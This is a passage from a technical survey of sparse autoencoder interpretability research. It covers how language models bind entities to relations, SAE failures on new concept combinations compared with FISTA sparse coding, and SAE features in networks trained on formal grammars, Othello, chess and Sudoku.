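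So the addresses are not lost. A program could recover more of them by using labels to combine features, as ActivationReasoning does for colours, although a probe on the raw activations would need the same labels and already gets everything right. The write-up calls the outcome "not a full dark-matter result", which seems fair, since the address is easy to find for anyone who knows what to look for. However, an SAE is supposed to help people who don't already know what to look for.

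### Order stored in the strength of a feature

Another small attention-only transformer stores relationships in a way that causes a different problem. *Order by Scale*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that this model encodes order by adding two vectors with unequal weights, rather than by using a separate direction for each position as in the formula with A and B. Suppose the first item gets a weight of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3, and an SAE has one feature for Paris and one for London.

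| Order | "Paris" value | "London" value | Active with a threshold of 0.2 | Active with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, London | 0.7 | 0.3 | Both | Paris |
| London, Paris | 0.3 | 0.7 | Both | London |

With the low threshold, a program detects both cities but gives the same result for either order. The high threshold detects only the city that comes first. No single threshold preserves both the cities and their order, but comparing the two values does. The comparison is reliable only if nothing else affects the values, and a low value can also occur when the text only hints at a concept, as "like a tomato" does with red.

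A 2026 follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, trained SAEs on a toy model of this kind, which copies pairs of tokens in order. In one SAE, the value of a single feature tracked how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second, with a correlation of 0.807. For 98% of the features, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling this one feature made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, or 77.8% of those for which the feature was active. Scaling has no effect on a feature whose value is zero, so the feature must have been active for about 64% of the outputs (49.8 divided by 77.8). For the other 36%, the SAE must represent the order in some other way, if at all.

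This result is better for SAEs than the one on addresses, because a single feature carries relational information and the model's output depends on it. But a program that only checks whether a value passes a threshold, as ActivationReasoning does, would discard that information. If a feature had a value of 2 for one order and 6 for the other, a threshold of 1 would not distinguish them. A threshold of 4 would, but someone would first have to discover that the feature means something different at different strengths. The usual method of labelling a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly could hide this, since those texts would all have the same order.

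### AlignSAE: slots reserved for relations

One can train an SAE to have convenient features rather than hope it learns them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, reserve one feature, called a slot, for each relation on a fixed list. In their main experiment, the SAE has 10,000 ordinary features and six slots for relations such as "birth city" and "university". They trained GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people and recorded its activations on questions like "What is Alice's birth date?"

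Training has two stages. The SAE first learns to reconstruct activations in the usual way. Then labels come in, and the loss becomes, in simplified notation:

L = L(SAE) + a L(slot) + b L(leak) + c L(answer)

L(SAE) is the ordinary loss for reconstruction and sparsity. L(slot) penalises the SAE when the slot for the relation in question is not the most active one. L(leak) penalises correlations between the slots and the ordinary features, so that information about relations stays in the slots. L(answer) trains a small add-on network to predict the answer from the slots alone. The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term.

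The slots responded correctly to question templates not used in training. Yang and colleagues also activated a different relation's slot in place of the right one, to make the model give, say, Alice's university instead of her birth city. These swaps succeeded 94.8% of the time. On questions that chain two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", the success rate was about four times that of a standard SAE.

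They also compared the SAEs by a measure called the mutual information gap, which is high when one feature is much more informative about a concept than any other. The standard SAE scored 0.000 for all six relations, so no single feature stood out for any of them. (This is why the abstract can claim an improvement of up to infinity.)

The slots correspond to relations because the supervised loss forces them to, and Yang and colleagues write that this mapping need not reflect how the model organises the information. A successful slot shows that a relation can be read from the activations, as with a probe, and a successful swap shows that the slot's direction can control the answer. Neither result shows that SAEs learn relations without supervision, and the standard SAE's score of 0.000 suggests that it did not learn them here.

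AlignSAE doesn't solve the problem of Alice and Bob either, because a "lives in" slot would fire for both of them. In the experiment, the facts came from biographies GPT-2 learned in training, so the model didn't have to track which fact in the prompt belonged to which person. Yang and colleagues suggest that slots could also represent entities or attributes. A solver would still have to match each person with the right city, and the slots would cover only people who had been assigned one.

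### Binding in full-size models

The two toy transformers use different schemes, so we can't safely generalize from either to larger models. Training data may be one reason for such differences. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns like ABA and ABB with arbitrary tokens. They then edited the internal representation of one pattern to see whether the network would follow the other. The edit almost never worked in networks trained on 200 examples, but always worked in those trained on 100,000 or more. In another task, matching entities with attributes, the diversity of the data again determined whether a general binding mechanism emerged, while the architecture made no difference. A toy model trained on 16 million varied prompts may therefore resemble a large model more than we would expect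 from its size.

In larger models, the closest parallel to the entity–relation address is in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). The researchers gave Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B short texts about several people or objects. In one example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They could tell from the activation at "Berlin" that the city belongs to the second person and the second relation. Two to five directions in the activation space were enough to do this almost perfectly. When plotted along the two main directions, the activations form a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

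The models also use this grid. Moving an activation to another cell changed which answer the model favoured, as the grid predicts. Disturbing activations within these few directions sharply reduced accuracy, while similar disturbances in random directions had little effect. Stereotypes made little difference. In texts that indirectly identify a CEO as female or male, Dai and colleagues could use the grid to identify the right person 94% of the time when the pairing went against the stereotype and 95% when it matched.

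However, the grid records positions instead of names. Berlin is linked to "the second person", and a solver would need another step to identify that person as Jose. An SAE feature for a cell of the grid would therefore be hard to label, much like the arbitrary tags that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. The grid also shifts with the subject of the text, and directions fitted to one kind of text did not reliably work on others until Dai and colleagues corrected for this. A detector fitted to texts about cities might therefore fail on texts about jobs. Dai and colleagues read the grid by regression on labelled activations and did not train SAEs on it.

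Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found something close to echo features in Qwen3-32B. Their prompts describe eight characters in four sentences each, and every description implies a trait such as patience or bravery. At the end of each sentence, a probe could decode the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It used different directions for the two traits, since its weights for "the current character is brave" and "the previous character is brave" were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11, averaged over traits).

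A program that reads SAE features could easily assign a property to the wrong character. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the activations at Bob's sentence represent both "the current character is cool" and "the previous character is tall". If the SAE had separate features for "the current character is tall" and "the previous character is tall", but both were labelled "tall", the program might conclude that Bob is tall.

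The model itself doesn't seem to make this mistake. Bogdan and Lindsey replaced activations in one prompt with those from another and watched for changes in the answer. When the question was whether anyone on the list is tall, replacing the activations at Alice's sentence changed the answer, while replacing those at Bob's had virtually no effect. When the question was who came after Alice, the information about her at Bob's sentence did affect the answer. So the model uses its record of the previous character to compare neighbours but not to look up facts, even though a probe can read those facts there. A program that looked them up there might get the right answer, but it wouldn't be using the model's method.

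Models also differ in how many facts they can track without mixing them up. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested this by giving open models lists of entities with assigned tasks and asking for one of the assignments. It defined capacity as the list length at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy with one pair. Median capacity was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones, with considerable overlap between the groups. In the Pythia family, often used in SAE research, capacity was 3 to 6 pairs for models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. A failure to find binding features in such a model may therefore be due to the model and not to the SAE.

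Some sentences are difficult even for much larger models. Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", in which "food" has to be linked to two people in different ways. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at completing statements about who prepares or consumes what. Several bigger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model could reach even 75% accuracy without understanding these sentences, by storing one link per object and guessing the other.

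Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models have developed better ways of binding. If so, the schemes found in smaller open models don't fully describe binding in the strongest models.

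## Combinations of concepts absent from training

Logical rules apply to any facts that meet their conditions, even facts that rarely occur together. If musicians in debt give lessons and Mira is a musician in debt, a solver should be able to conclude that she gives lessons, even when none of the SAE's training texts mentioned a musician in debt. The SAE couldn't have learned a composed feature for "musician in debt" from those texts, so the separate features for "musician" and "in debt" have to work together in a new combination.

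Ordinary text is a poor test because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model's activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from concepts they had defined. SAEs recovered these concepts poorly, which they attribute more to the dictionaries than to the encoders.

### Building activations from known concepts

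Each artificial input starts as a long list of concept strengths, nearly all zero. In most of the experiments, ten concepts are active, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. Multiplying the list by a fixed random matrix compresses it into a shorter activation. One experiment compresses 100 concepts into 47 numbers, and others use up to 10,000 concepts.

In the SAE's training data, concept 1 appears only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test inputs, concept 1 is always active and appears only with concepts from the second half. The training data includes every concept but none of the test combinations. The task is to say whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5, which guessing gets right half the time.

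Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured how well the features recover all the concepts, using the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, they pair each feature with a different concept, choosing the pairs that match best, and average the correlations between their values. An MCC of 1 means the features reproduce the concepts, apart from their order and scale. A solver may need any of the concepts, so the MCC matters more for it than success on a single question. With 10,000 concepts, a linear probe trained on the true strengths still predicted fairly well whether concept 1 was strong (an AUC of about 0.93), but its MCC was only 0.07.

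### A linear rule that fails on a new pair

Under superposition, a linear rule can fail to read a concept even if the concept is stored linearly. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. The earlier directions for music (1, 0), law (−0.5, 0.87), and sport (−0.5, −0.87) show how this can happen.

Suppose the training texts combine music with law, or law with sport, but never music with sport. We want to know whether music has a strength above 0.5. For an activation (x₁, x₂), this rule is right on every training text:

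x₁ + 0.58x₂ > 0.5

It works because law adds nothing to the sum (−0.5 + 0.58 × 0.87 ≈ 0). But sport adds −1 per unit of strength, so on a text about music and sport, the sum is the strength of music minus the strength of sport.

| Text | Activation | Sum | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music 0.9, law 0.6 | (0.6, 0.52) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Music 0.4, law 0.6 | (0.1, 0.52) | 0.4 | No | No |
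| Law 0.9, sport 0.6 | (−0.75, 0.26) | −0.6 | No | No |
| Music 0.9, sport 0.6 | (0.6, −0.52) | 0.3 | No | Yes |

If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the rule gets only 62.5% of the texts about music and sport right, and all its errors are misses. The activation still contains the information needed to classify these texts. Using the absolute value of x₂ gives the rule x₁ + 0.58|x₂| > 0.5, which is right for all three pairs, but its boundary has a bend.

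A feature in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE has the same limitation, because it activates when a weighted sum passes a threshold. Another feature could respond to music and sport together, but learning it would not reduce the training loss if the training texts never contain that pair.

The problem gets worse as more concepts are active at once. For example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering a million concepts, 100 of them active, takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical language model has around 4,000 dimensions. These estimates are rough because the formulas behind them leave out constant factors. In the simulations, the non-linear method needed about twice as many dimensions as its formula gives.

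### Encoding in one pass or in many steps

An SAE's encoder computes all the feature values in one pass. Sparse coding, an older method, has no trained encoder. It takes a dictionary D and searches, separately for each activation x, for the feature values z that minimise:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an "amortized" approximation to sparse coding, meaning that the encoder learns during training to approximate the best feature values quickly. It finds the best values for every activation only if it is flexible enough and trained well enough.

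Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a sparse coding algorithm called FISTA. For features that can't be negative, its basic steps are:

1. Set all feature values to zero.
2. Reconstruct the activation from the current values and subtract the result from the real activation. The remainder is called the residual.
3. Take the dot product of the residual with each feature's direction, multiply it by a step size η, and add it to that feature's value.
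4. Subtract ηλ from every value, and set any negative results to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values stop changing.

Each round applies the update z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ). FISTA also uses momentum, which means it starts each round a little beyond the current values, in the direction of the last change. This reduces the number of rounds it needs, typically to between 100 and 300.

The earlier activation, (1.5, 0.87), contains music at strength 2 and law at strength 1. The one-pass encoder returned 1.5 for music and 0 for law. The table shows the basic steps with the same three directions, η = 2/3, no penalty and no momentum.

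| Round | Music | Law | Sport | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.0007 |

After one round, only the music feature is active, as with the encoder. But the residual now points partly towards law, so the law feature switches on in round 2. A one-pass encoder can't make this correction because it never compares its reconstruction with the activation. FISTA also has no weights fitted to the combinations in the training data, so a new combination isn't especially hard for it if the dictionary is right.

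### The dictionary or the encoder?

With artificial data, the true dictionary is known and can be given to FISTA. In this "oracle" condition, FISTA's MCC was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones, and about 97% of its answers about concept 1 were right on new combinations. This held for every number of concepts, so the compressed activations contain the information needed to handle new combinations.

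Barin-Pacela and colleagues then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. They also tested DL-FISTA, which learns its own dictionary by alternating between finding feature values with FISTA and adjusting the directions.

| Dictionary | Method for finding the feature values | Typical MCC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE's | SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| SAE's | FISTA, starting from zero | 0.15 to 0.4 |
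| SAE's | FISTA, starting from the encoder's values | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| DL-FISTA's | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95, but about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts |
| True | FISTA | 0.83 or higher |

The encoder does not seem to be the main problem, because replacing it with FISTA and keeping the same dictionary still left the MCC far below the oracle's. With 5,000 concepts and the best choice of penalty, FISTA reached about 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.25 for the SAE's own encoder.

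The dictionary vectors had the right lengths but often the wrong directions. Their average cosine to the true directions was between 0.33 and 0.93, depending on the type of SAE, and fell to about 0.2 to 0.35 with 5,000 concepts. In that setting, the Top-K SAE activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 features when ten concepts were present, and fewer than 1% were correct. If a solver treated these features as facts, almost all of its premises would be false.

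The SAE's dictionary was still a useful starting point for learning a better one. With 100 concepts, DL-FISTA initialized from the Top-K SAE's dictionary began at an MCC of 0.87 and reached 0.94 after five rounds of updates. From random directions, it began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to reach the same score. Both starting points led to the same final result. With 5,000 concepts or more, starting from the SAE's dictionary no longer helped.

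That 0.87 also suggests the encoder was the bigger problem for this SAE. Its dictionary was good, with an average cosine of 0.93, but only 49% of the features its encoder activated were correct. More generally, an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together, so a limited encoder could cause a bad dictionary. Using FISTA after training wouldn't fix that dictionary.

A more powerful encoder doesn't fix the problem either. In a case with three concepts in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. It then recovered the pairs seen in training almost perfectly, but it misidentified every example of the new pair as one of those training pairs.

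Barin-Pacela and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the result. Their abstract in the conference proceedings attributes poor performance on new combinations to the encoder, and claims that replacing the encoder with FISTA substantially improves performance, even with an SAE's dictionary. Their updated full paper reports no consistent gain in accuracy from this replacement and attributes the problem to the dictionary. The measurements in the full paper mostly support its conclusion, except for the Top-K SAE.

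The largest experiments are weaker evidence because they used so little data. With 5,000 training inputs and ten active concepts in each, each of the 10,000 concepts appeared about five times on average, so it isn't surprising that neither the SAEs nor DL-FISTA could learn the directions. The results for 100 concepts are more convincing because the researchers tried up to 100,000 inputs. DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 over the first thousand inputs, while the ReLU and Top-K SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45. The JumpReLU SAE got worse with more data.

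### Correlated and hierarchical concepts

Real concepts don't occur independently of each other, whereas the artificial ones above mostly do. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates data that is closer to language in this respect. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The concepts vary in frequency, and some tend to occur together. About two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can occur only with its general one, the arrangement that leads to absorption. Two concepts directly under the same general one never occur together, just as no animal is both a dog and a bird.

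The SAEs had 4,096 features and trained on 200 million inputs. Even the rarest concepts appeared roughly 100,000 times, so a shortage of data can't explain the SAEs' errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each feature to the concept with the closest direction and measured how well the feature detected that concept. The best SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. As with the first-letter features, keeping more features active improved recall but lowered precision.

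The SAEs are at a disadvantage partly because they have only a quarter as many features as there are concepts, which makes them more likely to mix several concepts in one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to be too small as well.

They also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These gave the best reconstructions but poor features. When the researchers packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, the reconstructions improved further and the features got worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs seem to use the accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. So encoding in several steps doesn't guarantee a good dictionary. Unlike FISTA, though, Matching Pursuit never revises a feature's value to account for features it chooses later. The benchmark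 didn't include DL-FISTA.

The linear probes succeeded where the linear rules described above failed, probably in part because an active concept in SynthSAEBench usually has a strength of about 4 or 5, which is easy to distinguish from zero. In the other test, strengths vary evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule has to separate 0.4 from 0.6. SynthSAEBench also doesn't withhold any combinations, so it shows that SAEs make many errors even on familiar kinds of data, but it doesn't measure how much worse they get on new combinations.

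### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid artificial activations in *Sparse Transformer* by building a language model whose neurons they can use as the correct answer. They trained the five-layer model on simple children's stories. A standard transformer layer contains a block called an MLP, in which many neurons are usually active at once. In this model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors.

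Many of the neurons have a recognisable meaning. For example, one fires on loud noises and another when a character learns a lesson. A language model given descriptions of the neurons could predict with 87% accuracy when they fire, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 8,192 features, eight active at a time, on the output of the middle layer's MLP, so the true vectors would have been a perfect dictionary for it. The SAE reconstructed the output well, with an error of about 4%, but it didn't find those vectors. The average cosine between a true vector and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary was 0.465, an angle of 62 degrees. Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size, so the SAE did better than chance. Other sparsity levels and SAE types scored between 0.365 and 0.469.

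A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, scored 0.709. The researchers suggest that an SAE can reconstruct the output well using convenient directions that have little to do with the computation, while a transcoder has to imitate what the MLP does on many different inputs. This result, which comes from activations produced by real sentences, supports the view that SAEs have trouble learning dictionaries. It is not direct evidence about new combinations, because the SAE was trained on ordinary stories with nothing withheld.

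### How far the results carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction and that activations are sums of these directions. If an SAE fails on data made exactly this way, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model, where the assumption may be only roughly true. This reasoning holds if the SAE had enough data and the synthetic data isn't harder in some other way. For example, the random matrix that compresses the concepts may create worse overlaps than a trained model would.

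A success would prove less, because a new combination in the artificial data is always the sum of its parts, and a real model may represent it differently. *Beyond Decodability*, a study of image models, found that a linear classifier could often read the individual properties of an image even when the model didn't represent combinations as sums, and that those models failed on new combinations. Models represented combinations as sums only when the training data was very diverse. If a language model represents "musician in debt" as something other than the sum of "musician" and "in debt", even a perfect dictionary of the two concepts could fail on the combination.

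Some evidence suggests that compression in a trained network resembles a sum. Korznikov and colleagues trained a layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate their layer of 8,192 sparse ones. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and its weights resembled a weighted average of theirs, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings. But the researchers had built in the sparse neurons that this layer imitated, and ordinary language models may not have such units to compress.

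Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried DL-FISTA on real activations, using eight text classification tasks such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. On Gemma-2-2B, a classifier using DL-FISTA features was 95.8% accurate, compared with 94.6% for Top-K SAE features and 95.6% for the raw activations. On Pythia-70M, the scores were 92.4% for DL-FISTA and 92.2% for both the SAE and the raw activations. These differences are small, and the tasks contain no new combinations of concepts. The researchers point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. Such a test could remove every text about musicians in debt from the SAE's training data, then check whether the musician and debt features both fire on one of those texts. The language model wouldn't need retraining, although it would probably have seen the combination before.

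## Networks trained on explicit rules: formal grammars and Sudoku

SynthSAEBench tests SAEs on known concepts, but no network computes anything with those concepts. Games, puzzles and formal languages are closer to reasoning, because a researcher can train a network to follow fully known rules and then look for SAE features that match those rules.

When no SAE feature matches a rule, the SAE may have missed something the network represents, or the network may not represent the rule in that form and may reach its answers another way. Probes and interventions can help distinguish these explanations. A linear probe can show that the information was present in the network's activations, and edits along the probe's direction can show that the network is able to use it.

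### Board positions in Othello and chess

OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which researchers used linear probes to read the board position from the model's activations, and changed its next move by editing the stored position.

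In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues, who had published an early SAE study, looked for the same information in SAE features and found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Because probes and edits had worked on the same kind of network, the SAEs most likely missed information that was there.

Also in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used Othello and chess to compare SAEs by how well their features capture known facts about the board. *Playing Dumb* (2026) follows this approach to choose an SAE for the chess model Maia-2. It uses 93 labelled facts, such as whether a player is in check or a piece is on a certain square. For each fact, it finds the feature with the best AUC, then keeps the SAE whose best features score highest overall.

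These scores concern only the board position. Cao and colleagues studied the rules for changing it in Othello. A player may place a disc only on their own turn, on an empty square, and where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's. Linear probes on OthelloGPT's activations could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds of violation.

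Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activation moves from one turn to the next and compares the distances before and after a suspect move. Its AUC for illegal moves was about 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the feature values of the best of eight types of SAE. The detector combines changes in all the features, so the improvement doesn't show that any single feature stands for a rule. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

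Othello also gives some support to the other reading. In a study that Cao and colleagues cite, researchers described each of OthelloGPT's neurons by a list of alternative board patterns and found neurons for the trapping rule mainly in layers 5 and 6. If the network covers the rule with many special cases like these, it may have no general feature for an SAE to find.

### Brackets, arithmetic and simple sentences

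In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow explicit rules. Dyck-2 consists of matched brackets of two types. Expr consists of arithmetic expressions with the operator first, such as "add 7 3" for 7 + 3. The third, an English-like language, has only simple sentences, built from a vocabulary of ten words for each of six parts of speech.

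The table gives one string from each language and what a program could track, symbol by symbol, to continue it correctly. (Expr's real operators have only numbers for names, and differ only in whether they take one, two or three expressions.)

| Language | Example | What to track after each symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | ( [ ] ) | Brackets still open: 1, 2, 1, 0 |
| Expr | add negate 7 3 | Expressions still needed: 2, 2, 1, 0 |
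| English-like | old dogs chase cats quietly | Part of speech: adjective, noun, verb, noun, adverb |

In Expr, the count starts at 1 because the whole string is one expression. "Add" supplies that expression but takes two more, so the count rises to 2. If "negate" comes next, it supplies one of those two but takes one more, so the count stays at 2. Each digit then lowers the count by 1, and the string is complete when the count reaches 0. In general, a symbol that takes n expressions changes the count by n − 1.

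The transformers had two layers and 128-dimensional activations, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained SAEs on the first layer's output and inspected the features by hand. For each promising feature, they wrote an explanation and calculated the correlation between the feature's values and the explanation's predictions.

Many features matched the rules closely. In Expr, one feature fired when exactly one more expression was needed, with a correlation of 0.97. Others fired on adjectives (0.99), adverbs (1.00) and verbs (0.96), or on brackets at a depth of 11 or more (0.92). For some Dyck-2 features, the value at an opening bracket determined the value at the bracket that closed it.

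These correlations are much higher than those for most features in language models, but finding the features depended heavily on how Menon and colleagues trained the SAEs. Top-K SAEs had such features in all three languages. SAEs trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty mostly lacked them, although one had a feature for the last token of an Expr string.

The settings also affected how much of the activation an SAE preserved. The next table shows how often a transformer still generated valid strings when it ran on a Top-K SAE's reconstructions. The rows differ in what the researchers normalised (rescaled to a standard size), and each figure averages results over several SAE sizes and sparsity levels.

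| What was normalised | Dyck-2 | Expr | English-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 100% | 92% |
| Inputs only | 50% | 100% | 81% |
| Inputs and decoder directions | 3% | 69% | 50% |
| Inputs and reconstructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The SAEs with the ordinary penalty did worse in nearly every case, and their best average was 33%, on Expr. A carefully chosen SAE could do much better than these averages. But on a language model, where the right features are unknown, bad settings would be harder to recognise. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which reuses the English-like grammar, reports that settings carried over for one new type of SAE but not for the others.

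### Features that match a rule but do nothing

Menon and colleagues then tested whether the transformers used the features. They ran the second layer on the SAE's reconstruction and clamped one feature, fixing its value at every token. They tried 11 values, from the feature's observed maximum down to the negative of that maximum.

In the English-like language, only a noun can follow an adjective, so turning up the adjective feature should produce more nouns. Doing so had no visible effect on the mix of parts of speech or on the share of grammatical sentences. Clamping the Expr feature for "one more expression needed" had no visible effect either. Menon and colleagues print four unfinished strings that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the transformer wrote exactly those numbers whether they clamped the feature to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum.

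This failure differs from the one in Othello because the SAE did find a feature for the rule. One explanation is that the feature tracks the rule but doesn't affect the network's output. Another is that other active features carried the same information, which seems quite possible because the SAEs with features for parts of speech and bracket depth allowed up to 128 active features for an activation of only 128 numbers.

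When Menon and colleagues presented the work at the NAACL conference in 2025, they argued that SAE training should aim for causal features from the start. They proposed adding a third term to the loss, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. Let l₁ and l₂ be the feature values for two tokens in the same string, and let g be the function that turns feature values into the transformer's scores for the next token. The new term is the squared difference between

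g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, mixing the features of two tokens equally should give next-token scores halfway between theirs. To keep the changes small, the second token is always the one in the string whose feature values are closest to the first's.

With this loss, the English-like transformer responded to the features as expected from the grammar. Turning up adjective features produced more nouns, turning up verb features produced fewer verbs, and turning up adverb features produced more conjunctions and adverbs. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as these effects grew. Menon and colleagues connect this drop to the difficulty of separating correlated concepts, but the test itself may also cause it. If a clamped feature marks every word as an adjective, the transformer should put a noun after every word,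 and a string of nouns is ungrammatical.

For these three parts of speech, the same transformer had directions that controlled its output in the expected way, so the ordinary SAEs had missed something the network could use.

Training with the new loss produced no interpretable features for Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues suggest that the loss favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, and that these mostly act through the MLP rather than attention. An adjective, verb or adverb always allows the same kinds of next word, so the model does not need to attend to earlier words. But the words that can follow a noun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, and continuing a string of brackets requires information about all the earlier ones. Consistent with this explanation, changing only the MLP's output reproduced nearly the whole effect of clamping the adjective feature.

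So in Dyck-2 and Expr, we can't tell whether the transformers don't use the count or the SAEs haven't isolated the directions that represent it. A good way to find out would be to train a linear probe for the count and then edit the activations along the probe's direction.

### What a feature for a Sudoku inference would have to do

A Sudoku puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with some digits filled in. The solver must fill in the rest so that every row, column and 3-by-3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once.

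*Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators* (2023) writes a Sudoku puzzle as 729 propositions (9 × 9 × 9) of the form "row R, column C contains N". These form 324 overlapping groups of nine, and exactly one proposition in each group is true. For example, one group covers the nine possible digits for a single cell, and another covers the nine possible places for a 5 in row 4.

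Suppose the cell at row 4, column 5 is empty. Its row already contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 5 and 6, and its box contains 7 and 8. "Row 4, column 5 contains 1" must be false, because row 4 would otherwise have two 1s. The same reasoning rules out 2 through 8. Since one of the nine propositions about this cell must be true, the cell contains 9.

Sudoku players call this a naked single. In a hidden single, the cell might allow several digits, but it is the only place left in its row, column or box for one of them.

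A feature for naked singles should fire at row 4, column 5, but switch off if someone removes the 8 from the box, because the cell could then contain 8 or 9. It should keep firing if someone swaps all the 5s and 9s in the puzzle, since this changes the answer but not the logic. It should stay off at cells where the answer is 9 only because of a hidden single. Removing the feature should mainly affect the network's answers at naked singles. A program that used the feature would also need another feature to identify the digit.

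### SAE features in a Sudoku network

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for features like this in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles without writing out its steps. For each cell, HRM has a high-level state and a low-level state, each a list of 512 numbers. It revises both over 16 rounds and uses the high-level state to produce its answer. On very difficult puzzles, it got about 82% of the cells right.

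The high-level state carries the solution. When Rodrigues and Kang replaced it in the last round with the state from another puzzle, accuracy fell from 78% to about 12%, close to the 11% expected from random digits. The answers came closer to satisfying the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given digits.

They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on this state and compared each feature with nine yes-or-no targets for each cell:

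- whether the puzzle gave the digit
- whether HRM's current digit is correct
- whether that digit also appears elsewhere in the row, in the column or in the box (three targets)
- whether the cell is a naked single
- whether it is a hidden single for its row, its column or its box (three targets)

Their measure was the Pearson correlation between the feature's value and the target, which is 1 or −1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. A feature counted as specialised if its best correlation was more than twice as large as its next best, ignoring signs:

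|r(best)| > 2 |r(next)|

None of the features passed. The table shows four of those with the strongest correlations.

| Feature | Best target | Best correlation | Next best, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 | Same digit elsewhere in the box | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 597 | Given digit | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 1809 | Given digit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1542 | Correct digit | −0.37 | 0.34 |

The best correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variance, and none of the 14 features Rodrigues and Kang list has a naked or hidden single as its best target. They conclude that the dictionary does not split the state into constraint-specific features.

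That conclusion fits the correlations, but the test could also reject some useful features. A wrong digit can clash with its row and its column at the same time. If row clashes and column clashes have a correlation of 0.6, a perfect detector of row clashes would score 1 for row clashes and 0.6 for column clashes, and would fail the criterion.

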